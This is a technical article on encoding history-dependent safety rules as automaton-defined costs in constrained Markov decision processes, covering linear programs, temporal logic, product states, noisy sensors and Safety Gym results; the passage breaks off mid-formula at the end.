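# Automaton-defined costs in constrained Markov decision processes

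## Constrained decision processes and rules that depend on history

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment and collects rewards. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, researchers use these costs to express safety requirements. The agent should do its task as well as it can while keeping its expected costs within the limits. The simplest costs depend only on the present situation, such as contact with an obstacle, but many rules also depend on what happened earlier. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can track the events of a run and signal when such a rule is violated. A cost that depends on the automaton's state is an automaton-defined cost.

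Rules usually forbid something outright, whereas a limit on expected cost restricts only an average over many runs. Most of the difficulties in the subject concern whether such a limit can express what a rule was meant to forbid.

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building picks up parcels and sets them down at a desk. One corridor is wet, and the operator forbids the robot to enter it while carrying a parcel. Without a parcel, the robot may enter freely. When it has a parcel, it can take one of two routes. A detour earns a reward of 1 and never leads into the corridor. A shortcut past the corridor's open end always earns 2, but the robot drifts into the corridor with probability 0.1.

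### Rewards, costs and the budget

At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t and the agent chooses an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward r_t. This is called the Markov property, and it makes these problems tractable because an agent that knows the current state cannot improve its predictions of what comes next by remembering earlier states and actions.

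A policy π is the agent's way of choosing. It gives, for every state s, a probability π(a|s) for each action a. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run, and the usual choice is the discounted return, which weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Since the environment and perhaps the policy are random, the number of interest is an expectation:

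J_R(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

An ordinary Markov decision process asks for the policy with the largest J_R. The constrained version attaches a second signal to each step, a cost c_t, and defines J_C(π) in the same way with costs in place of rewards. The problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit d is the budget. With several costs there are several budgets, and the policy must respect every one of them.

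The standard reference for this model is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, reissued as an e-book in 2021). It covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and one of its worked examples is the control of flow and service at a single-server queue. An expected cost suits such problems because a network operator cares about average delay, and one late packet among thousands doesn't matter. Later work applied the model to prohibitions by choosing a cost that penalizes violations. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the simplest such cost, which is 1 for a step that leads to a state violating the requirement and 0 otherwise. Each episode ends at the first violation, so the expected cost is the probability of failure, discounted over time, and d can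 be set as a limit on that probability.

The robot's two routes fit this scheme. If one delivery counts as one run and the discount is left out, a robot that always takes the detour has J_R = 1 and J_C = 0, and one that always takes the shortcut has J_R = 2 and J_C = 0.1.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The standard algorithms for ordinary Markov decision processes, value iteration and policy iteration, improve the choice in each state separately until nothing changes. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) points out that they are surprisingly hard to extend to additional constraints. A budget makes this difficult because how much risk the agent can take in one state depends on how much it takes in all the others.

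The way round this is to stop describing a policy by its choices and to describe it by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action:

ρ(s,a) = the sum over t of γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The total reward J_R is the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, and the total cost J_C is the sum of ρ(s,a) c(s,a). *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes that the problem is linear in the occupancy measure, although a policy's value is a non-linear function of the policy. The non-linearity arises because the chance of reaching a distant state depends on the product of the choice probabilities along the way.

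Not every table of non-negative numbers describes a possible policy. The entries have to balance. For each state s′, the total number of visits must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ_a ρ(s′,a) = β(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a)

where β is the distribution of the starting state. These equations, the requirement that ρ is nowhere negative, and the budget Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d are all linear, and so is the objective. A finite CMDP is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly, and each further rule with its own budget costs only one more inequality. The policy comes back out by division: π(a|s) is ρ(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ(s,b) over all actions b. In states where that sum is zero the policy can do anything, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes,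 since the agent never gets there. The possible tables also form a convex set, a fact that *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses for runs of fixed length. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is thus the occupancy measure of some policy too.

The robot's program has only one decision, so the table has two entries, x for the shortcut and 1 − x for the detour. The reward is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, the cost is 0.1x, and x lies between 0 and 1. If the budget d is 0, the only feasible choice is x = 0, and the robot always takes the detour. If d is 0.1 or more, it always takes the shortcut. For budgets in between, the solution is x = 10d, so with a budget of 0.05 the robot takes the shortcut on half of all deliveries and the reward is 1.5.

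The linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. A learning agent usually has neither, so it instead penalizes cost with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, which is the dual variable of the budget inequality in the linear program.

### Why keep violations out of the reward

A simpler approach would be to drop the second signal and subtract a penalty w from the reward whenever the robot enters the corridor with a parcel. The shortcut would then be worth 2 − 0.1w on average and the detour 1, so the robot would always take the shortcut if w were below 10 and never if w were above 10.

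The threshold of 10 depends on the task rewards, which the author of the rule may know nothing about. Suppose the operator sets w = 15, which keeps the robot on the detour, and a colleague later doubles the value of every delivery, so that the routes earn 2 and 4. The threshold rises to 20, and the same penalty now lets the robot use the shortcut on every trip. A budget of 0.05 would still allow at most one violation in twenty deliveries on average. To set a budget, the author only has to decide what rate of violations to tolerate, whereas a penalty requires an exchange rate between violations and task reward.

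More rules mean more relative weights to set. Berducci and Grosu mention that realistic automated driving involves more than 200 requirements, from traffic law to comfort, and call settling their relative importance "highly non-trivial". They express the safety requirements as separate costs and give the reward for reaching the target.

This is a good argument against penalties but a weaker one for budgets, because a budget's tolerance is still a number. Someone who writes "must not" may have no number in mind, or may mean zero without having considered whether zero is attainable.

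### Writing the rule in temporal logic

A rule must be stated exactly before its violations can be assigned a cost. Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Pnueli was concerned with software such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and so cannot be judged by a final result. He reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to invariance, in which a property holds throughout a run, and eventuality, in which one situation guarantees that another will follow later.

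An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run. It combines basic propositions, which may hold at some steps of the run and not at others, using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the usual definitions. Xψ ("next") is true at a step if ψ is true at the following one. φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step from now until just before then. Fψ ("eventually") is short for "true U ψ", and Gψ ("always") is short for ¬F¬ψ.

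For the robot, let "pick" hold when it takes up a parcel, "drop" when it sets the parcel down, and "wet" at each step it spends in the corridor. Assume that at most one of them holds at a step. Three formulas then show the range of what one can write:

- G ¬wet: the robot never enters the corridor.
- F drop: at some point the robot sets a parcel down.
- G (pick → (¬wet U drop)): whenever the robot takes up a parcel, it stays out of the corridor until it sets the parcel down.

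The first is stricter than the operator's rule because it also excludes the empty robot. The third is slightly wrong, though it looks like a faithful translation. The reason depends on a distinction used throughout the theory.

Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made both notions exact in *Defining Liveness*, which treats a property as the set of infinite runs that comply with it. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could comply. Kupferman and Vardi call such a beginning a "bad prefix". A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that complies. For G ¬wet, any finite run that contains a wet step is a bad prefix. F drop has no bad prefixes, because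 however long the robot has waited, it might set the parcel down at the next step.

An "until" mixes the two. Alpern and Schneider use it as their example of a property that belongs to neither class: it forbids ψ from being late in one sense (φ must not fail first) and also insists that ψ arrives. So a robot that takes up a parcel and then parks in a dry hallway for ever violates the third formula, although it has never been near the water. The operator's rule contained no such demand. The remedy is the weak until, φ W ψ, which is also true if φ simply holds for ever and ψ never comes:

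G (pick → (¬wet W drop))

This is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are exactly the finite runs in which a wet step follows a pick with no drop in between.

This mistake is easy to make because "until" in English often doesn't imply that the awaited event will happen. It matters for costs because each cost has to be assigned at some time step. A safety violation occurs at a definite step, but a violation of a pure liveness property does not, so a learner that sees only finite stretches of experience can never observe it. Adding a deadline changes this. For example, "set the parcel down within 50 steps" is a safety property, because its violation is certain at step 51. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Every rule therefore has a part whose violation shows at a definite step, though for some rules, such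 as F drop, that part rules nothing out.

### The automaton

A deterministic finite automaton can detect a bad prefix without storing the run. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps only its current state, one of a fixed finite number. Parker (2011), in the Oxford lecture *Automata-based properties*, gives the standard definition. The automaton has a set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of symbols, a transition function δ that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, a starting state q0, and a set F of accepting states. If δ gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol, the automaton is total, and each sequence of symbols takes it along exactly one path.

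The term "accepting" can mislead here, because an automaton accepts the sequences it is built to recognise, and in this use those sequences violate the constraint. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the accepting states therefore represent violations.

The robot's automaton has three states: "not carrying", "carrying", and "violated". At each time step it reads one of four symbols, which are pick, drop, wet, and a blank if none of these holds. It starts in "not carrying", where pick takes it to "carrying" and any other symbol, including wet, leaves the state unchanged. From "carrying", drop takes it back to "not carrying", wet takes it to "violated", and pick or a blank changes nothing. No symbol leads out of "violated", which is the only accepting state. An automaton like this one, which enters a bad state as soon as a run breaks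 the rule, is called a safety automaton.

Other rules require the automaton to track different parts of the history. Parker gives the example "at most 2 failures occur", for which a chain of four states counts the failures up to the third. Quint and colleagues forbid their agents to dither, which in one dimension means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. No single move in that pattern is wrong, so the automaton has to track how much of the pattern the agent has completed. Because its memory is finite, such an automaton cannot represent a rule that requires an unbounded count, but it can represent any safety rule that can be written in LTL.

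Two deliveries can end on the same tile even though only one breaks the rule. In the first, the robot picks up a parcel, sets it down and then rolls into the corridor (pick, drop, wet), which leaves the automaton in "not carrying". In the second, it picks up a parcel and drifts straight into the corridor (pick, wet), which leaves the automaton in "violated". If the state of the decision process records only the robot's position, no cost function on states and actions can penalize the second robot without also penalizing the first. An engineer could add a sensor for the parcel and make "carrying" part of the state by hand, but no such sensor exists for dithering. The automaton supplies the missing memory in both cases. The decision process then runs on product states, each a pair of the robot's position and the automaton's state.

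## Compiling a rule into a violation cost

Turning the automaton into a cost takes three functions in the scheme of Quint and colleagues. A translation function T maps each transition of the environment (a state, an action and the next state) to one symbol of the automaton's alphabet. A recogniser feeds that symbol to the automaton and returns the state it reaches. A cost assignment G then gives each automaton state a number. With δ for the automaton's transition function, one step looks like this:

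q_{t+1} = δ(q_t, T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})) and c_t = G(q_{t+1})

The automaton returns to its starting state at the beginning of each episode. Quint and colleagues write the whole chain as a cost on single transitions, but the recogniser keeps its state between steps, so the same transition can be free on one occasion and costly on another. The delivery robot shows this within four steps:

| Step | What happens | Symbol | Automaton state afterwards | Cost |
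|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The empty robot rolls into the corridor | wet | not carrying | 0 |
| 2 | It leaves and takes up a parcel | pick | carrying | 0 |
| 3 | It drives towards the desk | blank | carrying | 0 |
| 4 | It drifts into the corridor | wet | violated | 1 |

Here the robot incurs a cost once, when it enters "violated". A designer could instead assign a cost to every step it spends there, which would change what the budget limits.

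Part of a rule's meaning depends on the translation function. If the robot sets its parcel down just as it crosses into the corridor, "drop" and "wet" hold at the same step, and a translation that emits one symbol has to choose between them. The translation function can also set thresholds. For the Atari game Breakout, Quint and colleagues wrote a rule that the paddle must stay near the ball. Their translation function locates both in the image and emits a symbol if the paddle is more than 10 pixels to one side of the ball and the agent isn't moving it back. The automaton reports a violation after three of these symbols in a row. The 10-pixel threshold turned out to be too strict for good play when the agent had to obey the rule without exception, a problem that inspecting the automaton would not have revealed.

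### The product state

The product of the environment and the automaton is itself a Markov decision process, and its transition probabilities over the pairs (s, q) come straight from the environment:

P((s′,q′) | (s,q), a) = P(s′|s,a) if q′ = δ(q, T(s,a,s′)), and 0 otherwise

The automaton adds no randomness, because the transition determines the symbol, which determines q′. The cost now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so all CMDP theory applies, including the linear program.

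A learning program needn't build this product in advance. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, run the automaton alongside the environment and track only its current state. They call this an on-the-fly product. Unlike a CMDP, their method has no separate cost or budget, because they derive the reward itself from the automaton and maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

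The policy must also receive the automaton state as an input. Suppose the robot passes the same fork twice per round, once carrying a parcel and once empty on the way back. Each trip earns 1 by the detour and 2 by the shortcut. With a budget of zero, a policy on product states takes the detour when carrying and the shortcut when empty, for a total of 3. A policy that receives only the position has to use the same probabilities on both trips, so it can't take the shortcut and earns 2. With a budget of 0.05 per round, the policy on product states earns 3.5 and the position-only policy earns 3.

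A learner that records only positions will also misestimate the cost of the shortcut. The expected cost is 0.1 on half of its visits to the fork and 0 on the other half, so the learner's estimate approaches the average, 0.05. This is wrong in both cases, and more data won't correct it.

Quint and colleagues therefore append the automaton state to the policy network's inputs, as a vector with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. The network learns to compress this vector into about log₂|Q| numbers, where |Q| is the number of automaton states. If the translation function has its own memory, for example to compare two camera frames, the policy also needs that memory, or the Markov property fails again.

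### When the events are wrong

All this assumes the symbols are correct. According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the literature takes both the specification and the observable events as given, although some work allows for noise in the events. Most work on noisy events concerns reward machines, which are the same kind of automaton but issue rewards instead of costs.

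An error in a symbol can leave the automaton in the wrong state after the step on which it occurs. Suppose the robot's gripper sensor misses one pick in five. On those deliveries the automaton stays in "not carrying", and a policy on product states will take the shortcut, since it has no cost in that state. The recorded cost is zero, so the policy appears to meet a zero budget, but the robot carries a parcel into the wet corridor on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of its deliveries. If the sensor misses a drop, the automaton stays in "carrying", and the empty robot incurs a cost for entering a corridor that it is allowed to use.

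Training makes missed events a bigger problem, because the learner finds behaviour that earns reward without a recorded cost. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports this effect for reward machines. Agents that treated uncertain events as certain learned to exploit the errors in their own model, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour.

One remedy is to replace the single automaton state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. If the sensor gives a pick a probability of 80 per cent, the robot is "carrying" with probability 0.8, and the policy receives that number. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, compute such beliefs from sensor outputs and learn the machine at the same time. Their agents did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. They also did better than agents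 with a recurrent network, which is the obvious alternative to supplying the automaton state but has to learn what to remember.

Beliefs are hard to combine across steps because sensor errors tend to repeat. Suppose a camera reports a 5 per cent chance of a pick at each of ten steps. The chance of at least one pick is about 40 per cent if the errors are independent, but still 5 per cent if they all come from one smudge on the lens. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) shows the pitfalls of combining noisy readings naively and gets better results with a model that accounts for these correlations. Its best method predicts the machine state directly, but the model has to be trained for a particular machine, so each new rule requires a new model.

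A violation budget d limits recorded violations. How closely these match real violations depends on the sensors, and lowering d does not improve the match.

### Several rules at once

With k rules, each product state includes one state from each automaton, so there are |S| · |Q₁| · … · |Q_k| combinations. In a 40-tile building, the robot's parcel rule gives 120 product states. Ten rules of three states each would give about 2.4 million. At three states each, the 200-odd requirements that Berducci and Grosu mention for automated driving would multiply the number of positions by more than 10^95. Many combinations can't occur, since two rules that both track the parcel always change together, but a linear program over such a product is still clearly infeasible.

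A learning agent avoids part of this problem by running the ten automata side by side and adding 30 numbers to its inputs, so the inputs grow with the sum of the automata's sizes rather than their product. It still has to learn what to do in the combinations of states it encounters, some of which it meets rarely.

A single rule can also require a large automaton. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that translating an LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a type that also covers liveness, can produce one doubly exponential in the size of the formula. That is the worst case. For ordinary cases, *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) lists sizes for several families of specifications. In one family of safety rules, the size, apparently a count of automaton states, is 18 for a small instance and 1,162 for a larger one.

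### A denser cost

A cost that stays at zero until the agent breaks the rule gives it little information to learn from. Quint and colleagues also point out that keeping violations rare may require a penalty that is large relative to the reward, which can make the agent settle early on an overly cautious policy. They propose adding a cost when the agent moves closer to a violation and subtracting it when the agent backs away.

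The method needs a potential Φ(q), a number for each automaton state that is higher when a violation is nearer. The new cost is

G′(q_{t−1}, q_t) = G(q_t) + β(γΦ(q_t) − Φ(q_{t−1}))

where β sets the weight of the added term. For the potential they use

Φ^π(q) = (1/2)^(E_π[t_v(q)] / t_base)

Here t_v(q) is the number of steps from a visit to q until the next violation, and t_base is a reference time, set to the episode length divided by the cost limit. Episodes of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25 give t_base = 40. If the robot is on average 40 steps from a violation in "carrying" and 120 steps in "not carrying", the potentials of those states are 1/2 and 1/8. With β = 1 and no discounting, picking up a parcel adds 3/8 to the cost and setting it down subtracts 3/8.

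The form comes from work on rewards by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), and its appeal is that the added terms cancel. Over a run of T steps,

Σ γ^{t−1} (γΦ(q_t) − Φ(q_{t−1})) = γ^T Φ(q_T) − Φ(q_0)

With γ below 1, the term for the last step approaches zero as the run gets longer, leaving −Φ(q_0), which depends only on the starting state. In short episodes, the designer has to set the final potential to zero to get the same effect. Every policy's total cost therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy for any fixed weight on cost does not change.

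A budget requires more than that, because it compares the total with a fixed number. The shaped total is J_C − βΦ(q_0), so a designer who keeps the old limit d permits an original cost of up to d + βΦ(q_0). For the robot, a budget of 0.05 would become 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175, which is enough to take the shortcut on every delivery. The designer has to lower the limit by βΦ(q_0) or check the original cost against the budget.

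The cancellation also assumes a fixed potential, but the potential Φ^π that Quint and colleagues use depends on the current policy, since a more careful agent takes longer to reach a violation. They estimate the times to violation from experience and update them between episodes. Within one episode the terms still cancel, but the constant Φ(q_0) changes from one update to the next. A cost estimate learned over many episodes can therefore combine an increase from one version of the potential with a decrease from another. The constant also differs between policies if each gets its own potential, and it is larger for those that violate sooner. So the argument that the optimum is unchanged applies only once the estimates have settled.

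In the experiments, the dense cost improved return at a given level of violations only when the penalty was small. With small penalties, agents earned high returns and committed many violations.

### The Safety Gym experiment

The main test of the automaton state used OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robots that reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the suite and reports baseline results. In their experiments, each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. The cost limit of 25 per episode therefore allows unsafe interactions on 2.5 per cent of steps.

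Quint and colleagues trained agents in the 12 constrained environments with the two simpler robots, Point and Car, and kept the limit of 25. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps, combined with a Lagrange multiplier. They compared a baseline with a version that also received the automaton state. Each cell below gives the baseline's result followed by the other version's, both relative to PPO without any constraint. Return and violations are measured at the end of training, and the cost rate is measured over all of training.

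| Environment | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.918 → 0.750 | 0.925 → 0.427 | 0.503 → 0.281 |
| Point-Goal2 | 0.021 → 0.195 | 0.062 → 0.083 | 0.155 → 0.078 |
| Point-Button1 | 0.343 → 0.252 | 0.296 → 0.129 | 0.218 → 0.128 |
| Point-Button2 | 0.166 → 0.251 | 0.255 → 0.130 | 0.118 → 0.141 |
| Point-Push1 | 0.692 → 0.549 | 0.496 → 0.042 | 0.543 → 0.061 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.670 → 0.938 | 0.295 → 0.173 | 0.258 → 0.148 |
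| Car-Goal1 | 0.803 → 0.825 | 0.475 → 0.295 | 0.445 → 0.284 |
| Car-Goal2 | 0.021 → 0.005 | 0.046 → 0.011 | 0.108 → 0.079 |
| Car-Button1 | 0.018 → 0.022 | 0.039 → 0.083 | 0.118 → 0.071 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.009 → 0.031 | 0.009 → 0.147 | 0.078 → 0.076 |
| Car-Push1 | 0.882 → 0.737 | 0.387 → 0.032 | 0.420 → 0.069 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.025 → 0.256 | 0.115 → 0.086 | 0.202 → 0.124 |

The cost rate fell in 11 of the 12 environments. The average cost rate across all 12 halved, from 0.26 to 0.13, while the average return hardly changed (0.38 and 0.40).

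Quint and colleagues also claim that the automaton state "strictly dominates the baseline in 6 of 12 environments". One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and strictly better on at least one. The count of six is correct if cost means the cost rate. If cost means the final policy's violations, the count is four: Point-Button2, Point-Push2, Car-Goal1 and Car-Push2. The automaton state improves return and both measures of cost only in the last three. The baseline doesn't dominate in any environment under either definition of cost.

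Ray and colleagues pair return with the cost rate, which supports the count of six, but they apply the rule only to agents that satisfy the constraint, and the table doesn't show which agents did. They define violation as the excess over the limit, whereas Quint and colleagues don't define their violation column. On the same 12 environments, the PPO-Lagrangian agents of Ray and colleagues averaged 0.36 for return and 0.26 for cost rate, close to the baseline here, but their violation averaged 0.03, compared with 0.28 here. The violation column in the table is therefore probably the final policy's total cost relative to PPO, and a value above zero needn't mean that the agent exceeded the limit.

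Some of the six wins are also weak. In Car-Button1 and Car-Button2, both agents earn about 3 per cent or less of the unconstrained return, so neither really does the task. In Car-Button2, their cost rates are nearly equal, at 0.078 and 0.076. The table does not report how much results vary between training runs, which makes such differences hard to judge.

The larger difficulty is that the rule doesn't depend on history. The translation function sorts the strongest reading from the robot's hazard sensors into one of ten levels, and contact with a hazard is the violation. The automaton state is a coarse summary of readings that the baseline also receives, so the improvement shows that a ready-made danger level helps a network learn. It is weak evidence about whether automaton states help with rules that require memory. The results date from 2019 and 2020, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang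 and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer benchmark for safe reinforcement learning.

### Rules that do need memory

Quint and colleagues tested such rules in Atari games, with a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. In Breakout they forbade four moves in a row in the same direction, and violations fell from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps with no loss in score. In the submarine game Seaquest, a rule against dithering cut violations from 1.61 to 0.081, but the average score dropped from 2,250 to 1,609. In each game the baseline agent's scores are identical whatever the rule, so it evidently trained without any penalty. These experiments therefore measure the combined effect of the penalty and the automaton state, and don't isolate the state's contribution.

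In a simulated running task, a rule forbade dithering in each joint, and the agents received the automaton state at every level of penalty. Without a penalty, they violated the rule 80.57 times per episode, about as often as the baseline (82.84). As the penalty rose, violations fell to 16.73 per episode. The reward rose from 1,459 to 2,524 under moderate penalties, then fell to 639 under heavy ones.

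The Atari experiments also included a filter that prevents violations. Before the agent acts, the program checks which automaton state the chosen action would lead to, and if that state is a violation, it substitutes the next-best action. With the filter on, there were no violations. In Space Invaders, agents trained with the filter and then run without it broke the rule against repeated moves 14.62 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.88 for the unconstrained baseline. Presumably these agents had never needed to learn the rule.

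The filter works because the agent always had a permitted action under these rules, most of which concern its own moves. But the delivery robot's drift determines whether the shortcut leads into the corridor, so a check on the automaton alone can't identify in advance which trips will end in a violation.

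## What a budget on expected cost limits

Suppose the delivery robot drifts into the wet corridor with a parcel and stays there for 5 steps. It then delivers the parcel, picks up another and drifts in again for 15 steps. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first violation and nothing afterwards, the run's total cost is 1. Assigning 1 to each visit with a parcel gives a total of 2, and assigning 1 to each step there with a parcel gives 20. For the same rule, a budget of 0.05 on expected cost therefore limits the probability of any violation in the first case, the expected number of such visits in the second and the expected number of such steps in the third.

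### Charging once, each time or every step

If the designer charges 1 on entry to "violated", which has no exit, and doesn't discount, the total cost C of a run is 1 if the robot breaks the rule at any point and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is therefore

E[C] = 1 · Pr(violation) + 0 · Pr(no violation) = Pr(violation)

so the budget limits the probability that a run breaks the rule. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take this undiscounted probability as their constraint and note that a product with the automaton reduces every LTL safety rule to it.

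The cost has to be incurred only when the automaton enters the "violated" state. In the scheme of Quint and colleagues, a cost of 1 on a state without an exit recurs at every later step. In a run of 1,000 steps, a violation at step 100 would then cost 901 and one at step 900 only 101, so the agent would lower its total cost by postponing the violation. Adding a state with cost 0, which the automaton enters one step after "violated", keeps the cost of a violation at 1 whenever it occurs.

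If only the first violation incurs a cost, a robot that has drifted into the corridor once can take the shortcut for the rest of the run at no further cost. This matters when violations result in wet parcels, but hardly matters when the violation is a collision that ends the run.

To assign a cost to later violations, the automaton has to leave "violated", and the designer must choose which state it moves to. If it moves to "not carrying", the robot can re-enter the corridor with the same parcel without adding any cost. If it moves to "carrying", every further step in the corridor is a new violation, so a 5-step visit counts as five. To count visits instead, the automaton needs a state for "carrying, in the corridor", which it leaves when the robot leaves the corridor. The budget then limits the expected number of visits. Every run that breaks the rule has at least one visit, so the expected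 number is at least the probability of a violation.

A charge for every step in that same state limits the expected time in violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relate this to the probability through Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances:

Pr(unsafe at some step) ≤ Σ_t Pr(unsafe at step t) = E[number of unsafe steps]

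A limit on the expected time spent in violation also limits the probability of a violation, but it can be much stricter than intended. If runs that break the rule spend an average of 20 steps in violation, a budget of 0.01 steps allows only one run in 2,000 to break it.

Wachi and colleagues accordingly call the limit on time a conservative approximation, whereas *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the cumulative constraint more lenient. Both can be right, because which constraint is stricter depends on the size of the budget. With runs of 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 1 per cent, keeping the expected time in violation below 0.01 steps ensures that at most 1 per cent of runs break the rule. Keeping the expected share of time in violation below 1 per cent allows the agent to spend nearly ten steps in violation on every run. *Safe Policies for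 Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relaxes a probability constraint to an average over time in this way, and notes that the averaged condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The Safety Gym limit is also generous, since an agent can meet it with 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

### Averages over runs

Two robots can have the same expected count of 0.1 violations per run even if robot A breaks the rule once in 10 per cent of its runs and robot B breaks it ten times in 1 per cent of its runs. An operator who has to apologise to each affected customer may care about the total, while one who has to shut down for the day after any violation would prefer B.

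Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show how widely total damage can vary between runs when only its expected value is limited. Their agent repeatedly chooses between "left", which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and "right", which ends the run. If expected damage may be at most c, the best stationary policy goes left with probability c/(1+c), so the damage follows a geometric distribution. With c = 5, 17 per cent of runs end without damage, 33 per cent have more than five units and 13 per cent have more than ten. A policy that remembers its past choices could instead go left exactly five times and then right, with the same expected reward and damage but no variation. The budget allows both policies and gives the learner no reason to prefer the steadier one.

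The meaning of a budget also depends on the length of a run. A budget of 0.01 per run allows ten expected violations in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent and each carries a 1 per cent risk, at least one violation in 1,000 runs is practically certain. Keeping the chance of any violation in all 1,000 runs at 1 per cent would require a budget of about 0.00001 per run. For a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day, a budget of 0.01 per delivery allows one violation every two days on average, while 0.01 per day allows one every hundred days. An author asked for a tolerance needs to know whether the engineer means per delivery or per day.

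Checking a small budget takes many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that expected cost can only be estimated, because computing it exactly would take infinitely many trajectories. Quint and colleagues average their Safety Gym results over the last 25 episodes of training. That may be adequate for a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, but an agent that breaks a rule in 1 per cent of runs has a 78 per cent chance of completing 25 runs without a violation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 1 per cent takes 299 runs with no violations.

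Some methods come with a guarantee that holds "with high probability". In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this means the probability that every policy chosen during learning meets the budget on expected cost, not the probability that a run stays within the budget.

### Violations far in the future

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as 0.37 and one at step 500 counts as 0.0066. A robot that is certain to break the rule at step 459 or later therefore meets a budget of 0.01.

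Discounting has a sensible interpretation if runs end at random. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step, the discounted cost of a first violation equals the probability that the violation happens before the run ends. Such runs last about 100 steps on average, so this interpretation doesn't suit a robot that works a fixed shift of 1,000 steps. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) leaves out the discount when limiting the probability of a high cost, because in many engineering applications "future threats are often as important as the current one".

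Designers have a practical reason to discount cost at the same rate as reward. Wachi and colleagues point out that a weighted combination of the two is then an ordinary discounted return, which standard algorithms can maximise. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that if reward is discounted and cost is not, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. For the delivery robot, the shortcut's extra reward is worth 1 at the start and 0.37 at step 100, but its risk is 0.1 both times. The robot should therefore take its risks early, but the product state does not record how much risk it has already taken.

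Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add this information to the state as a "safety level", the largest probability of a violation still allowed. The level starts at the budget, and at each step the agent chooses a level for every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the smallest achievable probability of a violation from its state. Their method keeps the agent within the budget during training as well, but it requires knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

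A designer can also keep the discount and tighten the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a target probability δ and an episode whose steps run from 0 to T. They scale the budget to the discount by multiplying δ by the average weight γ^t over the episode. The resulting guarantee on the probability of a violation is weaker than δ by the factor

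κ(γ) = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T+1)(1 − γ)γ^T)

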